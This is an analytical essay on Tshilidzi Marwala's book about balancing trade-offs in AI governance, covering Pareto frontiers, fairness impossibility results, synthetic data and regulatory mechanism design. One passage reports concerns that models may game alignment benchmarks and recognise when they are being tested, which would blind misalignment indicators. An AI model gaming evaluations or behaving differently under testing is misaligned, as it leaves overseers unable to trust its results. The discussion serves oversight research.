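# Tshilidzi Marwala's The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence

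## The book and its method for balancing benefits against harms

*The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a book by Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and heads the United Nations University (UNU). It covers AI governance, the laws, standards, policies and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Marwala argues that the aims of governance often conflict, so nobody can fully meet them all, and that a method from economics can help people choose among the compromises.

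Marwala was born in 1971 in Duthuni, a village in Limpopo province, and earned a doctorate at Cambridge in 2000 with a thesis on using neural networks to find faults in structures. He then taught in Johannesburg and ran the University of Johannesburg from 2018 to February 2023, according to his official United Nations University (UNU) biography, *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*. In March 2023 he began a five-year term as Rector of UNU (United Nations University, 2023). UNU, based in Tokyo, is both a think tank and a postgraduate university. The South African news site Daily Maverick, in *Academic Profile*, reported that it had 13 campuses in 12 countries when he was appointed.

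Springer published Marwala's book in November 2024 and, in its abstract, recommends it to researchers, practitioners, politicians, entrepreneurs and leaders. The book has an introduction, thirteen chapters on one trade-off each, and a conclusion. The trade-offs run from memorization versus thinking to globalization versus localization, and others concern data, truth, bias, computer hardware and regulation. Each of the thirteen chapters applies its trade-off to healthcare, interstate conflict and finance, fields in which Marwala had already published. In the acknowledgments, he thanks research assistants and says he used Google Gemini, a chatbot, to search for information. This account is based on the parts that are free to read, which are the front matter, the table of contents and most of chapter 1. Scopus, a citation database, lists ten citations of the book, but searches found no substantive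 review, so there has been little published outside testing of the method. Marwala has since published a longer book, *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Conflicting aims and the Pareto frontier

Marwala calls the task of reconciling conflicting aims in AI governance the balancing problem. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system needs a lot of patient data to be accurate, but the hospital also owes its patients confidentiality. A recommendation system that closely matches each user's taste can isolate users in groups with narrow views. People's priorities can also conflict. A developer may care most about precision, a regulator about safety and impartiality, and a user about privacy. Marwala treats the two kinds of conflict as one, although a loss on one measurement and a loss to one group of people raise different moral questions.

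His tool comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who worked around 1900. A Pareto improvement is a change that improves the outcome for at least one aim or person and worsens it for none. The Pareto frontier is the set of options from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Formally, suppose that each option x has scores f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), with higher scores being better. Option x dominates option y when fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one i. The frontier consists of the options that no other option dominates. Investors use the same construction when they look for the portfolio with the highest expected return at each level of risk. In a February 2024 article for UNU, *‘Greatest Good’ Exists Not at the Extremes*, Marwala recalls a framework for such decisions with many goals, which he and Stephan Heyns developed in 1998 to improve aerospace structures.

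The frontier helps rule options out, but it doesn't help choose among those that remain, because every move along it worsens one of the aims. On the choice between local and global economies, Marwala suggests that the ideal solution probably lies "inside the Pareto boundary". Taken literally, that is a mistake, because from any point inside the boundary one aim can be improved without worsening the other. He most likely means a point on the boundary, away from its two ends. That fits the article's title, but it still needs a reason, since nothing in Pareto's definition favours the middle.

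The same article describes a polluting factory that is Pareto efficient, and treats pollution rules as a departure from efficiency. Whether they are depends on which aims are counted. If the neighbours' health counts alongside output, a pollution rule can move the factory along the Pareto frontier, trading some output for better health without losing efficiency.

Chapter 1 uses utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the best action is the one that produces the most total well-being, to choose among the options on the frontier. For AI, Marwala takes this to mean weighing better healthcare, learning and environmental protection against lost privacy, prejudice and unemployment, and preferring the largest net gain. He then uses Pareto optimality to check that some people do not gain at the expense of others. The two principles conflict in ordinary cases. A system that saves a million people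 an hour each but eliminates ten people's jobs may be a clear gain to a utilitarian, but it is not a Pareto improvement. Marwala recognizes this difficulty and responds with a set of institutional requirements: ethical design, regulatory oversight, a place in the decision for the people most affected, and continuous monitoring. He does not give a rule for which principle takes precedence.

### The ten steps

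Chapter 1 then sets out a procedure for whoever is responsible for an AI system. In order, the steps are these:

1. State the goals. The good values, which Marwala labels G, may include efficiency, precision, user contentment and accessibility. The negative consequences, B, may include privacy problems, bias and unemployment.
2. Choose an indicator for each value. The share of correct predictions can stand for accuracy, and the frequency of data breaches or complaints for privacy.
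3. Gather data on every indicator for the AI systems now in use.
4. Look for Pareto improvements, meaning changes that raise at least one G indicator without worsening any B indicator. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, make sure that the gain in G brings no "unacceptable detriment to B".
5. Carry out the changes, beginning with those that add most to G and disturb B least.
6. Measure everything again, and keep repeating steps 4 and 5.
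7. In complicated cases, use multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for ranking options on several criteria with stated weights.
8. Check that the changes comply with ethical norms and with the law.
9. Ask users, developers, ethicists and the public about the effects, and revise the goals and indicators accordingly.
10. Document the procedure, the choices and the reasons for them.

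Marwala expects people to repeat the whole cycle as the data and the system change, which makes the odd order of the steps matter less. On a first pass, a hospital that followed the list exactly would install a change at step 5 and check only at step 8 whether the law allows it. Few hospitals would read the list so literally, and the legal check is easy to move earlier. The late position of step 9 matters more, because the people affected give their answers after somebody else has chosen the goals, and those answers can change only the next round.

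The wording of Step 4 has a gap because it protects only the B indicators. A change that makes a system faster but less accurate, with privacy and bias as they were, would pass, even though accuracy is one of the good values. The wording also excludes any change that reduces a harm and leaves every benefit the same, although economists would count this as a Pareto improvement and Marwala's own example depends on such a change.

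### Accuracy against transparency in diagnosis

The example is a medical AI system that diagnoses well but whose workings doctors cannot follow. Accuracy is the good value, which the hospital measures by the percentage of correct diagnoses and by how patients fare. Lack of transparency is the bad one, measured by how well health professionals understand the system's judgments and how satisfied patients are with the explanations they get. The hospital collects these figures and then looks for ways to raise transparency while keeping accuracy. Marwala proposes explainable AI, techniques that give people some insight into how a model reached its output. He wants to minimize any decrease in accuracy, which permits a small loss, but he adds that healthcare "should not tolerate sacrifices in patient care", which may permit none.

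Marwala gives no figures for the case, so the ones below are invented for illustration. Each of the four diagnostic systems has an accuracy and a score out of 100 for how well doctors understand its explanations. The last three columns combine the two numbers, with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on the explanation score.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Explanation score | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 0.97 |
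|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 30 | 62.0 | 87.6 | 92.1 |
| B | 92 | 70 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.1 |
| D | 85 | 90 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 85.2 |

A hospital that uses C should switch to B, which is better on both accuracy and explanation. That is a Pareto improvement, and costs aside, no sensible person would object to it. A, B and D form the frontier. A hospital that already uses A has no Pareto improvement available, because switching to B would gain 40 points of explanation but lose 2 points of accuracy, or two more wrong diagnoses in every hundred. Under a strict Pareto rule, the hospital has to keep A even if its doctors understand very little of it.

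Choosing among A, B and D takes a payoff function, a formula that combines several benefits and costs, each with a weight, into one score. Twelve of the thirteen trade-off chapters in Marwala's book have a section on one; the exception is the chapter on policies, standards, laws and regulations. His list of symbols gives U for the payoff, x for the configuration to choose, and Greek letters such as α, β and γ for the weights. With ingredients like these the usual textbook form, which is not a quotation from Marwala, is a weighted sum:

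U(x) = αG₁(x) + βG₂(x) − γB₁(x)

Here G₁ and G₂ are benefits, B₁ is a harm, and the best x is the one with the highest U. The totals in the table come from the simplest case, U = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × explanation.

D wins at equal weights, B wins at w = 0.9, and A wins at w = 0.97. B overtakes D at w = 20/27 (about 0.74), and A overtakes B at w = 20/21 (about 0.95). Each of the three frontier systems is therefore "optimal" under some choice of weights.

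The result also depends on the units. In the table, accuracy varies over only 9 points and explanation over 60, so "equal weights" heavily favour explanation. If an analyst first rescales each column so that its worst system scores 0 and its best scores 1, equal weights give B about 0.72 and A and D 0.5 each. The winner changes from D to B even though the hospital's values have not changed. A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose a fifth system scores 88 for accuracy and 76 for explanation. It is on the frontier because no other system dominates it, but it falls below the straight line between B and D, so no value of w selects it.

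Step 7 leaves these matters to multi-criteria analysis but does not specify a method. The choice matters because some methods add up weighted scores, while others rule out any option that does badly enough on a single criterion. The analyst also cannot simply ask people for their weights and trust the answers. Marwala's article on Pareto describes prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and concludes that a Pareto optimal solution may feel inferior to the person deciding. Doctors who now work with A would probably give more weight to its two extra points of accuracy than doctors who had never had them.

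### Fairness, thresholds and harms that resist measurement

Chapter 1 is inconsistent about fairness. When Marwala introduces the frontier, he writes that Pareto efficiency takes no account of fair distribution unless someone adds fairness as a goal, a constraint or both. Two sections later, he credits Pareto optimality with bringing fairness into the assessment of AI and refers to "the Pareto principle of ensuring equal improvement". The earlier statement is correct. A new diagnostic tool that helps only patients at expensive private clinics and leaves everyone else where they were is a Pareto improvement, but an unequal one. The principle does protect people from being made worse off than they are today, but that protection is worth most to those who are already well off.

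The ten steps weaken even that protection, because they compare indicators, whereas Pareto's original idea compares people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update raises a system's overall accuracy from 92% to 93%, but accuracy for one patient in ten falls from 90% to 84%. The update passes step 4 because the accuracy indicator has risen and no other has changed, even though a tenth of the patients are worse off. The hospital can catch this by measuring accuracy separately for each group, which amounts to adding fairness as a goal, as Marwala's earlier statement requires.

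Step 4 also depends on what counts as "unacceptable." Marwala presents the step as an application of Pareto efficiency, but it allows harm up to some limit, and Pareto's definition includes no such limit. Deciding whether explanations that doctors can follow justify two more wrong diagnoses per hundred is a moral and medical judgment. It is also partly an empirical one, because doctors who understand B may catch enough of its errors to make up the difference, and an indicator of the machine's accuracy alone would not measure that.

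Thresholds may nevertheless suit Marwala's convictions better than weights do. In a short version of his argument for Forbes Africa, *Challenging but Necessary* (2024), he calls transparency and accountability "the bedrock" of reducing AI's risks and earning public trust, so it would be odd to trade them away for other benefits. Marwala (2026), in *Rational Opacity*, goes further, arguing that even the best decision by statistical standards is unjust when nobody can give the reasons for it, challenge it or take responsibility for it. On this reading, transparency is a minimum requirement. If the hospital requires an explanation score of at least 60, system A is excluded whatever weight accuracy has, leaving B and D on the frontier. If it requires at least 75, only D remains. Somebody still has to set the minimum, but they can do so by considering what patients are owed instead of how much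 transparency to give up for more accuracy.

Making a change in step 5 and measuring the result in step 6 is reasonable when the hospital can undo the change. If an explanation tool confuses doctors, the hospital can remove it the following week. But nobody can recall medical records once they are public, and Marwala's suggested indicator for privacy, the frequency of data breaches, registers the harm only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing separately about reversible and irreversible threats. In a later article for United Nations University, published in August 2026, Marwala warns that a learning system may perform flawlessly in testing but adopt unforeseen strategies in use. He wants stress testing, real-time monitoring and independent oversight to become standard. In the ten steps, a stress test would fit most naturally before step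 5.

Some harms have no working indicator. A useful indicator must change as the harm grows, and it is doubtful whether any does so for misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review,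 though it redacted nothing.

Cotra (2026) writes more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A good result on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its report, that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes.

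This is a problem for the ten steps. If the B indicator for misalignment has the same value whether the danger is small or large, no proposed change can worsen it, and step 4 accepts every change. Multi-criteria analysis cannot correct this, because weighting an indicator that never changes has no effect on the ranking. In another 2026 article for United Nations University, Marwala asks what proxies AI systems use and which values their objective functions omit. The same questions apply to a payoff function that a ministry or a hospital has drawn up.

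Marwala has a good reply to much of this. Hospitals, companies and governments already make these trade-offs, mostly without writing anything down. A hospital that buys A in preference to B and D on the raw scores above has acted as if accuracy had a weight of more than 0.95, even if nobody there has thought about it. Under steps 1, 7 and 10 it would have to state its goals, weights and reasons, and a patients' group could then object that the weight is absurd or that the list of harms is incomplete. This is an advantage over a committee deciding by feel, but it depends on the hospital publishing the record. Step 10 favours publication by calling for openness, but doesn't specify who gets to see the record. The reply is weaker for harms that nobody can measure. An organisation can record that misalignment, for example, has no reliable indicator, but someone must then decide how much caution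 that ignorance calls for, and the ten steps contain no rule for this.

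## Data, accuracy and unavoidable bias

Marwala's ten steps start with improvements that sacrifice nothing and turn to trade-offs only when no such improvements remain. In his November 2025 article for United Nations University, *Why AI Governance Must Be Built on the Mathematics of Learning*, he argued that engineering cannot eliminate these trade-offs. The article grew out of a keynote speech at a conference on electronic governance in Abuja, Nigeria. He writes that policymakers often assume developers can eliminate bias, error and opacity. A regulator who acts on that assumption may set standards that no system can meet, which can hold back useful systems or let harm continue under a false claim of fairness.

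Marwala doesn't think every fault is unavoidable. *Algorithm Bias*, his 2023 article also for United Nations University, describes face recognition systems that do badly on African faces because their training data contain too few of them. Developers can remove that fault with better data. A sensible rule would require them to remove the faults they can, and to justify their choice where they can only exchange one fault for another. Applying that rule requires telling the two kinds of fault apart, and Marwala's mathematics does less to distinguish them than he suggests.

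### Three results from learning theory

Marwala's first support is the bias-variance trade-off. In statistics, bias is how far a method's predictions fall from the truth on average, if someone trained it many times on fresh samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the variation that no model could predict from the available data. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay. A model that gives every patient the overall average hardly changes with the sample, but it is systematically wrong about the very old. A model with a separate adjustment for every combination of age, diagnosis and ward has little bias, but each combination contains few patients, so its predictions swing with the sample. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as Marwala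 writes.

Very large models do not always follow this pattern. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at the size where a model could first fit every training image exactly. As the models grew further, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They propose that a larger family of models contains smoother functions that fit the same data, and that the training method favours those functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced the effect with simple linear models and argues that decades-old theory can account for it. Belkin and colleagues still thought the classical curve was the better guide for networks too small to fit all of a very large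 dataset.

A bigger problem for Marwala is that statistical bias and discrimination are different things. A hiring model could predict a prejudiced employer's decisions without statistical bias and so reproduce the employer's prejudice. The bias-variance trade-off therefore gives regulators no reason to tolerate discrimination.

Probably approximately correct learning, his second support, is a way of stating what a sample of data can guarantee. "Approximately" refers to a margin of error, and "probably" to the chance that the sample was not a freak. A simple version, which is a special case of a bound that Wilson gives, covers a choice among M candidate rules using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

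true error ≤ error on the sample + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a bank chooses among 1,000 scoring rules using data on 10,000 past applicants, and accepts a 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample (δ = 0.05). The margin is then about 2.2 percentage points. For a minority with only 300 of those applicants, it is about 13 points. Marwala is right that the uncertainty is real, but the bank can reduce it by collecting more data on the minority, which need not hurt anyone else. The guarantee holds only if new applicants come from the same population as the old ones, so it would no longer apply if the bank used its rule in another country.

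The third support is the No Free Lunch theorem, that no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a model has to label three new patients as ill or healthy. There are eight possible sets of right answers, and averaged over all eight, any prediction gets half the labels right. But hardly any of the problems in such an average have a pattern to learn, whereas real ones usually do. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, that neural networks suit this structure, and that the theorem may therefore not restrict machine learning in practice. The lesson Marwala draws from the theorem, that a model succeeds only within the context of its data and assumptions, is still good advice, though the example of the bank that moves abroad supports it better.

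### The COMPAS dispute

The strongest part of Marwala's case is a conflict between definitions of fairness. His example is COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that US courts have used to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

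Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct, and that one leads to the other. Four quantities are linked by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
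- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

Counting people in an invented example shows why it holds. The two groups below each have 2,000 people, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70%) | 700 | 280 |
| Everyone rated high risk (reoffenders ÷ 0.8) | 875 | 350 |
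| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 175 | 70 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group 1 as in group 2.

Equalizing the false positive rates creates another disparity. If the court keeps the PPV at 0.8 and lowers group 1's false positive rate to 4.4%, the tool must miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. If it instead sets a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30% for both groups, a high-risk rating is right 87.5% of the time in group 1 but only 64% of the time in group 2. In the Broward County data on 6,150 defendants, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated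 that matching the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof applies to any way of arriving at a score, including a panel of human judges. Marwala is therefore right that no programmer can fix the conflict, but wrong to call it an expected result of using complex models without understanding their limits.

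### How much of the conflict developers can remove

The theorem rules out perfect fairness by every definition at once. It leaves open how large the remaining unfairness has to be, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked that out. They assume that a risk score is right on average for the population as a whole, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% do reoffend. They then add up, with weights, how differently the score works in the two groups. For yes-or-no outcomes,

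total unfairness = mean squared error × (group 1's share of reoffenders − its share of non-reoffenders)

In the example above, group 1 makes up 71% of reoffenders and 38% of everyone else, so the second factor is 0.33. A developer can't change this factor, but halving the prediction error halves the total unfairness. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one form to another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. Unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't prove that either group has fared well.

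Allowing small differences between groups also helps. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested five real datasets and found many models that came close to equality on all three measures, even with moderate differences in base rates. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3, the false positive rates are 18.2% and 11.2%, a gap of 7 points. Letting the PPV differ slightly, at 0.82 and 0.78, cuts the gap to 3.4 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on every measure requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but these conditions are looser than a reader of their theorem might expect. Even a gap of 3.4 points may still be unacceptable when the penalty is jail.

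The base rates may also be wrong. Courts record arrests, and police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of each group reoffend, but police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 36% and 20%, and the conflict would appear in the data although the groups behave identically. Adjusting the dataset can't replace better measurement. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which researchers resampled the data to equalise base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

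Base rates can also change in response to the rule a court or lender adopts. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal PPV are achievable together in a model where people adjust their conduct to the classifier. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect classifier can achieve both only if people's responses equalize the base rates.

Some conflict usually remains after all this, and someone has to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives a Pareto frontier between fairness and predictive power for a related problem, with the base-rate gap setting its slope, but as in Marwala's book, the frontier doesn't determine which point to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests starting from the decision that the result will inform. If a high-risk result leads to detention, equal false positive rates matter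 most, because each false positive is a person the state detains needlessly. If it leads only to a second medical test, equal false negative rates may matter more.

### Impact assessments and complexity

Marwala wants regulators to replace goals such as "eliminate bias" with what he calls risk-based realism. Regulators would require algorithmic impact assessments, in which developers document how complex a model is, how well its data represent the population, and the fairness trade-offs involved. He credits the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, with increasingly recognising uncertainty, but wants both to also treat sample size and generalisation (how well a model performs on new cases) as matters for governance.

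The assessments are a good idea, and the COMPAS dispute suggests what they should include. A court that buys a risk tool should see the base rate, the PPV and both error rates for each group, with the number of people behind each figure. It should also see the vendor's reason for equalising one measure over another, a choice that a single fairness score would hide. The assessment should also report how much the gaps narrow at the best accuracy the vendor could achieve. Otherwise a company could cite the impossibility theorem to excuse a gap several times larger than the theorem requires.

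Marwala's proposal that scrutiny should rise with a model's complexity is less convincing. Wilson measures complexity by how far a trained model can be compressed, and by that measure a model with billions of parameters may be simpler than its size suggests. A regulator who counted parameters would rank models differently. Complexity is also a poor guide to harm, because even a simple risk score can help send someone to jail. It works better as a rough proxy for what a general-purpose model can do, and Marwala does write that the aim is to catch more powerful and riskier models. In an August 2026 article for United Nations University, *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, he proposes questions that would be more useful to a regulator: what decision the AI influences, who bears its errors, and who can override it.

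### Accuracy and truth

Even a complete impact assessment would mostly contain averages, which Marwala has long warned against trusting too far. In a July 2024 article for United Nations University, he defines accuracy as agreement with a given dataset or expected outcomes, and argues that people wrongly take it for truth. When he asked Google's chatbot Gemini who his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala, was, it described a former head of the University of Johannesburg known for his work on AI, which roughly fits Marwala himself.

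Marwala blames the mean squared error, a common training measure, because it suits quantities that vary smoothly, whereas a statement is either true or false. This explanation is doubtful because chatbots learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, and developers usually score those predictions with cross-entropy, which suits discrete choices. He also explains, more convincingly, that the internet contains far more about him than about his grandmother, so the likeliest answer described the wrong person. His example of a doctor who is right about 813 patients in every 1,000 points to a clearer distinction between accuracy, which describes a whole set of answers, and a single patient's diagnosis, which is either right or wrong.

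Some of Marwala's other examples involve faults that checking individual answers would not have fixed. A system that predicts productivity from hours and emails may miss an employee close to burnout because it doesn't measure strain. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain" because it had learned from past hires, who were mostly men. The employer has to measure something other than hours and emails, and Amazon needed a better standard for a good candidate than its own hiring history.

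Marwala returned to the theme in July 2026 at a conference on AI and the law. According to the University of Johannesburg's *Africa must shape its own AI future* (2026), he said that "accuracy is not truth", just as correlation is not causation. He also questioned whether courts should rely on probabilistic tools where the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. That objection would be decisive if a court used a risk score as evidence of guilt, since even at a PPV of 0.8 one high-risk rating in five is wrong. But bail and parole decisions depend partly on what a person will do next, which nobody can prove, and the alternative to a score is a human guess. Chouldechova points to a large literature in which data-driven instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. Using scores in sentencing is harder to defend, because a longer term punishes someone for an act that is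 only predicted.

### Synthetic and measured data

One proposed remedy for unrepresentative data is synthetic data, which a computer model generates. In a 2023 article on algorithmic bias, Marwala calls such data "fake" and a last resort. He describes the dilemma of a developer who has too few African faces and must use those same faces to generate the missing ones. He thinks this can work only if the original set, however small, includes every kind of person in the population.

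Marwala was more hopeful two months later, when he, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) wrote in *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* that synthetic data could fill gaps in datasets, protect privacy and cut the cost of collection, especially in developing countries where data are scarce. In their example, a model trained on data from 20 men and 12 women is 97% accurate for men and 65% for women. Adding synthetic data for eight women raises accuracy for women to 85%. The example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that the method works.

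The bank example shows why a gain of that size would be hard to get. Eight generated records of women do not narrow the statistical margin if the generator learned only from the original 12. Synthetic data can add information when the generator also draws on another source, such as a physical simulation or expert knowledge, and the brief allows for both. For example, a developer who knows that a face remains the same face in poor light can usefully generate darker copies of it, but this technique cannot supply a kind of face that the dataset lacks.

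Privacy involves the kind of trade-off Marwala's book is about. The brief lists the absence of personal information as a benefit of synthetic data, but warns that a generator that copies its source too closely can expose the real people in it. The fidelity that makes the data useful therefore also creates a privacy risk. *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (De Wilde, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a United Nations University guideline that Marwala co-wrote, is slightly more careful. It says synthetic data "should not" represent actual people, whereas the brief's summary table says it "does not". The guideline adds the danger that institutions will generate data about marginalised groups without involving them.

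The guideline's 13 recommendations include that developers document any remaining bias, publish quality metrics, watermark synthetic data to show their origin, and validate models on real data. They also include that governments agree global quality standards and enforce them locally. Validation on real data is probably the most valuable recommendation, because a test on synthetic cases can only confirm the generator's assumptions. The 13 omit a 2023 recommendation to prioritise non-synthetic data where possible, which is a pity because it was the closest to Marwala's original warning.

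Both the brief and the guideline also anticipate that the web will fill with generated material, which developers will then use for training. The brief warns that generative models might collapse as a result. Sampling is part of the reason. If a dialect word appears in one text in a thousand, and a model produces 1,000 texts at that rate to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case a successor trained only on those texts could not learn it. Rare features disappear first, so the people synthetic data was supposed to help may lose the most.

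The warning has since spread beyond specialists. RMIT Vietnam's *The hidden costs of using ‘synthetic data’ to train AI models* describes models that decline in quality and produce more false information when they rely too much on generated data. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls for traceability and clear labels, partly to preserve model performance. Both are overviews for general readers and offer no experiments on how much generated data is too much. The sampling example suggests keeping the measured texts in every round of training as a precaution, so that the rare word never drops out. Developers can do that only if they can tell measured texts from generated ones, which is the best argument for the watermarks that Marwala and his co-authors recommend.

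## Regulation by companies, governments and international standards

Watermarks, impact assessments and quality standards help only if developers adopt them, so someone has to make sure they do. In the abstract of his book, Marwala writes that self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules, "must coexist with government control". He likewise wants binding law to coexist with policies and standards, and global rules with local ones. In *Standards for AI Governance Are Necessary for Africa’s Flourishing Future* (2024), he hopes for African policies that are "locally relevant and globally connected".

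Coexistence doesn't settle whose rule prevails when a company and a government disagree, but Marwala's 2026 articles come closer to answering that question. In a July article for United Nations University, *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, he grants that companies know the technology and can react quickly, but argues that self-regulation without democratic backing and enforceable accountability only reflects preferences and is not governance. Law, meanwhile, usually assigns blame after the harm, so he wants policymakers to decide which trade-offs a law should address before legislators draft it. Under this approach, companies may still write detailed rules, but a public authority decides what the rules are for. *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis that goes further and calls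 for binding rules anchored in the constitution instead of self-regulation.

A government can do little with its formal authority if it cannot judge what companies tell it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, warns that policymakers rarely have expertise in AI and so come under pressure to leave decisions to industry. In the interview *You Can’t Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It*, Marwala says they need enough fluency "to recognise when a company's claims don't hold up". Fluency does not help with facts that a company withholds, and for those he proposes a rule borrowed from sharing a cake.

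### The cutter-chooser rule

Two people can share a cake fairly without trusting each other if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. If the cutter makes two pieces that she likes equally, she is sure to get half by her own estimate, and the chooser is sure to get at least half by his because he takes the piece he prefers. This rule is a small example of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties produce an intended outcome.

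In *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, a March 2026 article for United Nations University, Marwala compares the developer to the person who cuts a cake and the regulator to the person who chooses a slice. The developer discloses its training data, potential biases and safety limitations, and proposes ways to test the system. The regulator then picks the strictest or most revealing test. Marwala argues that because developers know this in advance, they have a motive to be accurate from the start. He would treat safety limits the same way, with developers proposing several and the regulator free to choose the most cautious.

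The analogy fails in two ways. The person choosing a piece of cake can see both pieces, but a regulator cannot see what a developer has left out. And someone who cuts a cake unevenly gets the smaller piece, while a developer who proposes weak tests is just tested less rigorously.

As a made-up example, suppose a developer knows its model has a flaw that tests A, B and C would catch with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

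| Tests the developer offers | Test the regulator picks | Chance that the flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 10% |
| B and C | B | 50% |
| C | C | 90% |

Adding a test to the menu can raise the risk of exposure but never lower it. A developer with something to hide therefore offers only C, and the flaw goes undetected nine times in ten. Marwala writes that a developer who understates risk makes tighter oversight more likely. That would supply the missing penalty only if the regulator discovered the understatement, which is unlikely when C is the only test offered.

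A developer does better by disclosing a flaw than by hiding it if the regulator can run tests outside the menu and q × F > g, where q is the probability of getting caught, F the fine and g the gain from concealment. Suppose that hiding the flaw is worth €100 million and the fine is €600 million. With test C alone, q is 0.1 and the expected fine is €60 million, so the developer hides the flaw. If the regulator instead runs test A on one model in ten, picked at random, q rises to 0.18 and the expected fine to €108 million, which is just enough to make disclosure the better choice. If the fine were half as large, the regulator would have to run test A on about three models in ten.

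EU law now lets regulators inspect general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and fine their developers. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand the same access as the developer's own employees, including the model's weights and source code. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which tests they run. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers can be fined for incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so a company with a turnover of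 €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The evaluation unit's small staff is a weak point. The unit had 36 people days before these powers took effect in August 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Random testing suits a small unit if each test is good and the fines are large.

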